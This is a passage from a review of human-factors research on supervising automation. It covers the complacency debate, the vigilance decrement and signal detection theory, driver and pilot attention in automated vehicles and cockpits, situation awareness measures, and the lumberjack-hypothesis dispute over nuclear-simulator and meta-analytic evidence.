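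People don't always overrate a reliable machine. The students in Skitka's study thought their aid was worse than it was, but they had heard a warning about its errors and used it for little more than an hour. A driver who has owned a car for three years has seen it work many more times and may have forgotten the warnings.

The model brings many findings together, including the effect of constant reliability, the need for competing tasks and the errors of experts. It is less useful for prediction because it includes many influences on complacency but not their strengths, so almost any result can be explained afterward by some combination of workload, personality and motivation. The feedback loop is easier to test. It predicts that a person who has met no failures will check less and less, and that the first noticeable failure will interrupt this decline. An experiment that recorded checking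 over time could disprove this. Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that monitoring grew more efficient over time is some evidence against it, if greater efficiency meant checking at better times rather than just checking less.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Wiener asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, criticized the term more harshly, with David Woods in 2002 and Erik Hollnagel in 2004. They called complacency a folk model, meaning everyday psychology presented as science.

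Dekker and Hollnagel had three complaints about folk models. The models replace one broad label with another, as when someone defines complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into something measurable. They are hard to prove wrong, because an investigator can find complacency behind any missed signal. And people apply them too widely, taking a term from a laboratory task and using it for a ship's bridge or a cockpit, where conditions are different. Hindsight makes these problems worse. Once investigators know which reading mattered, the crew's failure to look at it seems to need a special explanation, although the crew had dozens of other readings to attend to and could not have known which would matter.

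The critics made the same case against the concept of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Saying that a crew crashed because they lost situation awareness may mean only that they didn't know something investigators know now. It doesn't explain why the crew saw the situation as they did, or why that view made sense to them.

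Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had defined these concepts precisely enough to measure them, and that the experiments could have come out differently. The claim about complacency, for example, was that people monitor a machine less well when they have other tasks and its reliability stays constant. That claim would have failed if people had monitored just as badly with no other tasks, or equally well under constant and variable reliability.

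They also argued that situation awareness is different from performance. A pilot can understand a situation fully and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, while another may have lost track of events and be saved by luck or a good standing procedure. The concept is useful because awareness and performance don't always go together. Researchers can ask people what is happening around them and score the answers separately from what they do.

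The two sides are partly discussing different uses of words such as "complacency". The reply is convincing for experiments in which researchers vary reliability and count missed faults or eye movements. Those experiments use "complacency" to mean a measured drop in checking, which is explained by the competing tasks and the machine's steady record. The criticism is stronger against accident reports, where nobody varied reliability and the only evidence of complacency may be the accident itself. Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard applies to both experiments and accident reports, and experimenters have only sometimes met it.

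An investigator can also meet this standard by establishing what a crew should have checked, how often, and what they did instead. The evidence from the *Royal Majesty* is good enough to do this. At each hourly plot, the officers could have compared the GPS position with that from the nearby Loran-C receiver. This would have taken about a minute, and by the second afternoon the two positions were miles apart.

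## How alertness falls during a watch

Supervisors also miss failures because people usually get worse at watching as time passes, even when they have no competing tasks and just one thing to watch. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, was the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

### Mackworth's clock test

Much of the evidence for that limit came from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searched their radar screens for small blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

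Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a plain dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in his results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch. Later studies of many other watching tasks found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, so it can happen during an ordinary commute.

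Alertness usually falls only moderately during a watch. Klein and Feltmate's historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces results from three laboratories in which people watched for about 30 signals an hour. Detection rates started at roughly 67 to 85 per cent and ended at 50 to 75 per cent. Half an hour is therefore a fair estimate of when most of the loss has occurred, but people still catch many signals after that.

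Mackworth also found ways to reduce or remove the decline. A telephone call during the watch helped, as did a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be more attentive made no difference. Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain why the telephone call helped, since answering a telephone provides little rest.

### Two reasons for missing a signal

A watcher may miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they notice something but don't think it worth reporting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, separates these causes by counting false alarms as well as hits.

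The theory assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength on the watcher. Signals make stronger impressions on average, but some non-signals seem strong and some signals seem weak. The watcher sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow normal curves of the same width, then:

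d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher c means a stricter criterion.

Suppose a watcher detects 80 per cent of signals at first and 67 per cent half an hour later. Either cause could produce this fall, but the rate of false alarms would depend on which one it was.

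| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, if only the criterion changes | 67% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Later, if only sensitivity changes | 67% | 11% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Becoming stricter can be sensible. If a proportion *p* of events are signals, a watcher who wants the best expected result should report an impression only when a signal is at least this many times as likely as a non-signal to produce it:

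[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for reporting a signal is a likelihood ratio of 9 if a tenth of events are signals and 19 if a twentieth are. People who have practised with frequent signals may therefore start a watch too ready to report them, and become stricter as they learn how rare signals are. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation.

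For someone supervising an autopilot, a miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the figure for the rarer signals drops from 19 to 0.19, and the watcher should report even faint suspicions. A driver who starts to require stronger evidence because hazards are rare is then making a mistake, even if they can still see the hazards as well as before.

### Memory load and pace

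Two of the first teams to apply the theory, in 1963, got different results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity held steady, whereas Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1977 John Swets, who had helped develop the theory, reviewed several dozen studies. He concluded that watchers consistently became stricter, and that this often accounted for the whole decline in detection. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent. The evidence therefore mostly favoured a change of criterion as the explanation for the decline when signals were rare and events came slowly.

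In an experiment published in 1979, Parasuraman investigated under what conditions sensitivity falls. People listened to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a tone every time and had to pick out the slightly louder ones, which meant remembering the usual loudness. After practice, everyone listened for 45 minutes.

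Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if everyone became stricter about what they counted as a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to compare sounds with a remembered standard at the faster pace. In a second experiment, with flashing lights at the faster pace, sensitivity again fell only when the task relied on memory. Klein and Feltmate are not sure that memory is the crucial difference. The louder tones closely resembled the ordinary ones, so listeners may have become habituated to the sound.

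In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many with slow or simple tasks. But some of that loss may be an artefact. If a watcher who already makes almost no false alarms adopts a stricter criterion for responding, only the hits visibly fall, and the change can be miscounted as lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues raised this objection in 2016 and tested it with a task that produced more false alarms. People had to respond to words that named four-legged creatures, and some of the other words were decoys that named creatures without four legs. When the researchers analysed only the responses to targets and decoys, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

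More recent studies have varied the strength of the signals, which also lets researchers identify lapses, when a person misses even an obvious signal because they are not paying attention at all. The first such study, by McCarley and Yamani (2021), found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the method found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. Klein and Feltmate still consider it premature to reject a loss of sensitivity for all watching tasks. Such a loss remains plausible in fast, memory-heavy tasks, but it is the least certain of the three changes.

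### Exhaustion, underload and mind wandering

Signal detection theory describes the decrement but does not explain it. According to resource theory, watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can replenish it. If so, a harder task should produce worse detection, a steeper decline and more strain.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend this account in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They reject the older view that watching takes little effort and that performance falls because people are under-stimulated. They argue that ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain link the decline in performance to changes in mental resources, and that watchers become less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. The National Academies describe hormonal evidence of strain from a three-hour experiment from 1971, in which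 adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during a quiet watch as well as during a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals.

However, forcing oneself to attend to something dull may also be stressful, so stress does not prove that a resource has run out. Another possible explanation is the underload account, in which people disengage because the task gives them too little to do. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008), in *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, describe this as a withdrawal of attention caused by low arousal. If this account is right, a busier or more varied task should help. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, applies the idea to partly automated cars, whose drivers only have to monitor the system.

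Experiments that change the workload have produced conflicting results. In the FAA's *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, people watched a simulated radar display with different numbers of targets. They slowed down over time only with 16 targets, the largest number, and the slowing seemed unrelated to any major change in arousal. This supports resource theory. But in several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decrement, although they missed many signals throughout. Other researchers found that a small amount of extra mental work removed the decrement and a larger amount brought it back. Stimulants can also reduce the decrement, as caffeine did in jumping spiders, which is what one would expect if low arousal were part of the cause.

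Mind wandering may also cause this decline. A watcher whose thoughts drift will respond normally most of the time but occasionally miss something obvious or notice it very late. The radar experiment fits this pattern fairly well, since people's average response time rose mainly because very slow responses became more common. Mackworth's telephone call also fits, if it brought wandering thoughts back to the task. This explanation is compatible with the others, since thoughts may wander because the watcher is tired or the task is dull.

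*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) reports two experiments in which people did a driving-like tracking task for about 12 minutes while responding to some symbols and ignoring others. Attention declined at different times on different measures, and the timing also depended on how fast the targets came. The researchers took the results to support both overload and underload, along with a third explanation, opportunity cost, in which people put less effort into a task as the alternatives start to seem more worthwhile.

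### Forty minutes in an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether alertness falls when people supervise a car. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. At intersections they passed stopped vehicles, some parked safely and some in dangerous positions that the automation could not detect. The drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw a dangerous one.

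Drivers detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start and reacted more slowly, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Afterwards they rated the task as demanding and stressful. They had no telephone, passenger or other task, so complacency caused by competing work cannot explain the decline.

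The same researchers then tested 60 drivers to find out whether they performed worse when monitoring was harder. Some drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and others every four. For some, the vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road, and for others the side was unpredictable. Drivers detected fewer hazards at the faster pace and when they could not predict the side. According to Rice University's release on the study, accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88 per cent.

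Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload caused the decline in detection. Their results support part of that conclusion, because underload should have made the busier drives easier to monitor, and they were not easier. But resource theory also predicts a steeper decline on the harder drives, and the differences in steepness were not statistically significant. Detection fell mostly between the first and second ten-minute periods, then levelled off.

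Some of the decline may also have come from drivers adjusting to the true hazard rate. The share of stopped vehicles that were dangerous fell from 10 per cent in the practice drive to about 5 per cent in the main drive. The drivers made fewer false alarms over time and their criterion became stricter, as it should have if they were learning that hazards had become rarer. The researchers also reported a loss of sensitivity, but they measured it with an index called A′. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which a stricter criterion lowers A′ even though true sensitivity stays the same.

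Drivers on the harder drives missed more hazards but did not rate their workload or stress significantly higher than the other drivers did. They may not have noticed that the conditions were making them worse at spotting hazards. If so, drivers cannot rely on how hard watching feels to judge how watchful they are.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler asked 18 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 where their attention was during a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. The pilots had to cross two points at set altitudes. They could let the flight computer plan and fly the descent, or they could choose the altitudes, speeds and starting points themselves while the autopilot still steered along the route.

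Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as what came next), or something unrelated, such as dinner. The pilots gave 144 answers in all.

| Situation when the pilot was asked | Answers | Task at hand | Flight in general | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight computer managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
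| Pilot selecting the steps of the descent | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| On the way to meeting an altitude or speed target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| On the way to missing one | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Using the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off those controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The higher level of automation seems to have done part of what its designers hoped for. Pilots who used it thought less about immediate tasks and more about the rest of the flight. It did not noticeably increase mind wandering. Pilots had unrelated thoughts more often when the descent was going well, at either level of automation, and when they had nothing to adjust.

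This pattern could mean that pilots know when it is safe to let their minds wander, as Casner and Schooler suggest. But pilots can judge this only by whether the flight appears to be going well. When an autopilot masks a developing fault, as it did on the China Airlines 747, the flight appears to be going well when the pilots most need to pay attention.

The pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 answers came from the less automated descents, so the comparison between levels is imprecise. The percentages may also understate mind wandering in ordinary flying, because the arrival was short and unusually demanding, the pilots knew researchers were assessing them, and some may not have wanted to admit to daydreaming.

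A later study by the same researchers made monitoring the pilots' main task. According to UC Santa Barbara, uninterrupted pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50 per cent of the time, and these thoughts often led them to miss events. Interruptions, such as calls from air traffic control, kept pilots from tiring but also made them miss events. Overall, pilots missed a quarter of the events they were supposed to catch.

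### How simulated hazards differ from real ones

Real hazards are much rarer than those in the driving simulations. In Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment, the car travelled 40 miles and passed either 32 or 64 dangerous vehicles, or one every 0.6 to 1.25 miles. Corcoran and colleagues (2019) found that the driver of one advanced car with partial automation had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. By that comparison, the simulated hazards were between 120 and 400 times as frequent.

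The simulation could therefore understate the problem, because people generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. But the task was unusually hard in other ways. Fog hid each stopped vehicle until it was about 53 metres away, and the vehicle was then visible for only a third of a second. Dangerous vehicles differed from safe ones only in sticking out 38 centimetres into the lane. A lorry standing in the lane is far more obvious and stays in view until the driver reaches it. Broadbent reviewed the laboratory work in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline for signals that remain visible. But a driver may still see the lorry too late to stop.

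Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) compared laboratory watches with driving in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*. They listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals, frequent background events and a prolonged task, and looked for them in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving vigilance. Tasks that belonged to normal driving had, on average, only 36 per cent of these features. For another 46 per cent, the publications did not give enough detail to tell. Researchers reported how often signals occurred for only 21 per cent of the driving tasks, so it is difficult to say whether the tasks presented hazards at a realistic rate.

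The psychologist Peter Hancock argued that the decrement often comes from the artificial displays used in laboratories. Greenlee and colleagues replied that detection still declined in their simulated drive, although the road scene moved and was fairly realistic. Movement and realism therefore do not prevent the decrement, but the hazards in their drive were brief and faint, which made it more like a laboratory watch than most journeys are.

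In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, with and without their Level 2 systems. While driving, they also did a detection task that measured how quickly they responded to a signal. Their performance declined more over time with the automation on than in manual driving. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Because the decline was greater than in manual driving, it is not just the ordinary effect of a long drive. However, responses to an added signal measure alertness, not how many real hazards a driver would miss.

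Time on watch may also matter less than how long the supervisor has gone without anything to do. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, watching its altitude, speed, heading and flaps. Whenever it made a significant change, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers made short waits much more common than long ones so that volunteers couldn't use the length of a wait to prepare for the next change.

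The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits, which suggests that people can begin to disengage within a minute or two, well before the half-hour decline Mackworth measured. Their eyes explored the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye movements distinguished the two states. The volunteers were all between 24 and 31, and the longest wait was about a minute and a half. Someone supervising an airliner in cruise or a car on an empty motorway can have nothing to do for far longer.

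## How supervisors lose track of the situation

A supervisor whose attention has drifted has to catch up, or regain situation awareness, before they can judge whether to take over. The American engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels in the late 1980s.

Suppose a driver is supervising a partly automated car in the overtaking lane, and a van in the next lane is closing on a slow lorry. At the first level of awareness, perception, the driver sees the van, the lorry and the gap between them. At the second, comprehension, the driver realises that the van is much faster than the lorry and is running out of room. At the third, projection, the driver expects the van to pull out within a few seconds. A driver who reaches only the first level could describe the scene accurately and still be startled when the van moves over.

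Supervisors have to keep track of the machine as well as the road, including whether the car has detected a van. Endsley describes the out-of-the-loop problem as difficulty staying aware of both the automation and the system it controls. A person who is out of the loop is slow to notice a failure and then slow to understand the resulting situation.

### Measuring awareness

Endsley's best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions. A driver might have to say where the nearest vehicle is, whether it is gaining on them and which vehicle will have to change lanes first. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. The questions cover different levels of awareness, so the experimenter can tell when a driver saw a vehicle but did not understand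 what it was about to do.

SAGAT pauses the task to question people, which can't be done on a real motorway and may change how they do the task. It also tests only what people can report from memory, so a pilot who cannot recall the fuel level but knows where to find it will score badly. Some researchers count knowing where to look as part of awareness, and they prefer to leave the displays on and time how quickly people answer. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested whether brain measurements could assess awareness without interruptions, using electrical recordings from 29 people and near-infrared light in 24.

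*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. This fits the argument by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that the two do not always go together.

### Controlling and watching

Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens (1982) compared people who controlled a moving system by hand with people who watched an autopilot control it. Both groups had to detect sudden changes in how the system responded to its controls. The people who controlled it by hand detected these changes better. Practice at controlling also helped people detect changes when they later switched to watching.

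Supervisors lose track partly because they don't get the information that a pilot flying by hand gets from every movement of the stick. If a correction that worked a moment ago now has too much effect, the pilot feels the difference at once. A supervisor sees only the combined result of the fault and the autopilot's response to it. But Ephrath and Young's results from a busy cockpit simulator suggest that the advantage of flying by hand has limits.

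Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied decisions instead of movements. People made choices in a car-navigation task with five levels of control: they decided alone, received advice from an expert system (a program that recommends what to do), approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto that choice, or left everything to the system. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

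People who had left everything to the system took longer to make their next decision and had lower situation awareness than people who had been deciding for themselves. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. It was in comprehension, not perception, so people with automation still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for the task.

That pattern suggested to Endsley and Kiris that people had not stopped watching, since they would then have known fewer of the facts. The automation had not hidden the information either. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the options and work out why one is better, while someone watching a program choose can read the same information without doing that work.

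People remember material better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, which memory researchers call the generation effect. This parallel makes the explanation plausible, but the navigation experiment did not measure mental processing directly. The main problem it found was also a delay, which matters much less when choosing a route than when avoiding a lorry.

Endsley and David Kaber got a more complicated result in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people did a simulated control task in which the computer could take over different parts of the work. Automating the execution of decisions helped most during normal operation, but people who no longer carried out the actions recovered worse when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options was accompanied by lower workload and higher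 situation awareness. Passive processing therefore can't fully explain how supervisors lose track of the situation. A person who no longer has to choose may use the spare capacity to understand the situation better, or may stop thinking about it.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

If more automation improves normal performance but weakens people's grasp of the situation, its benefits and drawbacks should grow together. Wickens and his co-workers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls. Their term "degree of automation" covers both how much the machine does at each stage of a task and how far through the stages it goes. A system that chooses and carries out an action therefore has a higher degree of automation than one that only organises information.

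*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a test with a simulated NASA robotic arm. People moved the arm by hand, followed an orange line that showed the right path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours with automation that worked perfectly and then did seven trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed.

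The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy in the normal trials, but its users had the worst results on the last trial. The line alone improved normal performance and did little harm when it was wrong. With the line, people still had to move the arm themselves, so they had more reason to keep checking where it was going.

The hypothesis does not mean that less automation is always better. Suppose a higher degree of automation gains *G* each time it works and causes an extra loss *L* each time it fails. If it fails with probability *p*, it is worthwhile on average when:

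(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

If one failure does 200 times as much harm as one success does good, a higher degree of automation is worthwhile as long as it fails less than once in 201 uses. People will therefore underrate it if they see only the accidents and overrate it if they see only normal operation.

### The evidence from 18 experiments

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of the hypothesis in 2014. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, counting results as different only if the difference was statistically significant. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is:

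tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal performance on the automated task | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Performance on that task after the automation failed | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
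| Normal performance on other tasks | 8 | +.29 | .042 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The benefit in normal running is the best-supported result. The evidence for the two harms, to performance during failures and to awareness, is weaker. Their p values come from one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had made a prediction, but two-sided tests would give about .06 and .10. The workload result is weaker than it appears in the table, because the published test statistic implies a one-sided p value of about .11. Tau measures how consistently results change, not by how much, so designers cannot use these figures to estimate how many more failures people will miss.

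Wickens acknowledges that the loss of awareness was weak, and that a correlation between awareness and performance when the automation fails does not show that one causes the other. The researchers had also counted some errors, such as following bad advice, as indirect signs of lost awareness, so those errors can't be independent evidence that lost awareness causes errors. Critics who call situation awareness a folk model make a similar complaint.

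Onnasch and her colleagues thought the harms rose most sharply when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a complete failure, so this is weaker evidence than the average suggests. Both were by Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach, so other teams need to test the boundary. The robotic-arm experiment supports it, but Endsley and Kaber found higher awareness when choices were automated, which counts against a simple version of it.

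### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Of those, only the air traffic control experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman had a result for performance after a failure, and the meta-analysis recorded that result as no effect.

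In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) report an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the workings of a whole plant. They thought this kind of setting was missing from the research. Eight three-person crews each worked under four conditions, from manual procedures to highly automated ones.

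Each scenario began with a routine test of the valves that release excess pressure. One valve stuck open, so the procedure software could not move to its next step. The crew could deal with the fault by closing a second valve in the same line. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the pressure-relief system back into use, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

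*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that more automation did not significantly affect workload or how well crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The overall difference in awareness between the four conditions was borderline (p = .05), but a test for a steady rise gave a clearer result (p = .01).

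With more automation, however, the operators themselves reported worse cooperation with the system and more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop.

### Objections and replies

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues agreed that researchers needed more studies with professionals, but they thought this one could not support its conclusions.

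The study had only eight crews. With that many, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that statistical power might have been low and added data from two more scenarios. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and .70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, which makes a large effect unlikely in this simulator. But that figure assumes an effect of a particular size, and there could still be a smaller one.

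The awareness measure is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added in 2024 that ratings made at the end may reflect what people had worked out by then rather than what they knew when the fault occurred.

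Jamieson and Skraaning replied that operators had to keep the stuck valve in mind because it mattered throughout the scenario, and that freezing the simulator would have disrupted the work. They also argued that Wickens's group was inconsistent in rejecting their measure after accepting indirect signs of awareness in the meta-analysis. That charge is fair, but the questionnaire is still not a good record of what operators knew from moment to moment. The result better supports the conclusion that operators understood which readings mattered than the conclusion that automation made them more aware of the plant's changing state.

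The experiment also did not measure normal performance, so it could not show whether gains in crews' routine work offset any loss during a failure. An earlier French experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed, did measure it. In that experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. But the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and judging from the reported statistics, there were only about six of them.

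Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' complaints too quickly, since the complaints matched the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that people may dislike automation because it is new to them. The complaints and the performance scores may not conflict as much as they seem to. Each operator gave ratings, while each crew of three produced a single performance score, so the ratings were based on more data. Skilled crews may also notice that they are losing track of the situation and work harder to compensate.

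Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that researchers can rank real workplaces by degree of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe trying to classify six realistic plant scenarios by counting what the controllers, protective systems and operators did. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on what they counted. Airlines had a similar problem when they told pilots to think in fixed levels of automation. Several dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer in ways that do not form a single scale, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration working group. Ranking is easier in an experiment that compares several versions of one tool, as the valve experiment did.

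### What counts as an automation failure

In the nuclear experiment, a valve failed while the procedure software worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues objected that the lumberjack hypothesis is about failures of the automation itself, such as software that recommends a wrong step, and this objection led to the longest argument. They thought it quite plausible that working software would help a crew manage a broken valve.

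In response, Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define failure too narrowly or too broadly. Counting only the sudden loss of an automatic function leaves out many accidents, while counting anything the operator did not expect makes the definition too broad to explain much.

One proposal separates the simple loss of a function from "systemic failures", in which the automation acts on bad data, works outside the conditions it was designed for or hides a fault by compensating for it. Another category covers breakdowns between people and machines, such as when a system has modes that its users don't know about. The autothrottle on Asiana 214 did what its designers intended, so on the narrow definition it had not failed. The cars in the Volvo experiment had not failed either, because they weren't designed to brake for a rubbish bag.

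In the exchange that followed, Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve represented many real automation failures, but she rejected most of their other conclusions. She also objected that their categories mixed causes with effects, and that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had wanted to give experimenters more realistic failures to test and were only beginning to study how people respond to them.

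Driving research suggests that studies of automation need a wider variety of failures. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 automation failures in studies of road vehicles and found only two studies that used a systemic failure. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) preferred to focus on the information the machine gives its users, including its current targets, whether its data are valid and whether it is nearing a limit.

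Some failures are easier for a supervisor to notice than others. The procedure software in the nuclear experiment could not proceed, which gave the crew a reason to look for a problem, but the robotic arm kept moving smoothly towards the table. A study of failures that stop the machine may therefore find little loss in performance, while a study of failures that let it carry on may find a large one, even if both use the same people and the same degree of automation.

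### Accidents as evidence

Endsley's main evidence from outside the laboratory was a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron compiled in 2019. By Endsley's count, 58 per cent involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, 27 per cent confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 per cent trouble operating it. Some cases involved more than one problem.

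Gawron's list is good evidence that experienced crews, not just students at a computer, can lose track of an automated system, but it is weak evidence for the lumberjack hypothesis. It contains events that went wrong because of automation and leaves out flights on which crews with the same equipment noticed a fault and dealt with it. It also has no comparison with less automated aircraft. So even if 15 of 26 crews lost awareness, we can't tell from the list how often crews lose it, or whether they would lose it less often with less automation.

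Endsley also disputed Jamieson and Skraaning's interpretation of earlier experiments with small samples. For example, controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study did worse when the aid failed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .14). Endsley read this as a trend that supports the hypothesis, while Jamieson and Skraaning counted it as a failure to find the effect. The study had only 20 controllers, so the result is too uncertain to settle the disagreement.

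Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what the hypothesis predicts. Endsley holds that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, and that competing tasks, poor displays and other conditions also affect their likelihood. One experiment that finds no effect cannot refute a claim about likelihood, particularly if its crews had a clear display. Jamieson and Skraaning object that Wickens's group presented the trade-off as a general rule. They argue that if it holds only under some conditions, its supporters should say which ones and test them in realistic settings.

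The best-supported claim is that automation can leave people slower to understand and correct a failure, even when the relevant information is in front of them, and that this is more likely when they no longer choose or carry out the actions themselves. The laboratory evidence for this is fairly good, and the accidents show that it happens to professionals too. Wickens also reports an air traffic experiment in which 48 people with experience of the work used an aid that recommended ways to avoid conflicts. Their performance dropped clearly when the aid made its first bad recommendation, which sent one aircraft towards another. But the experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it could not test whether a higher degree of automation made the drop worse.

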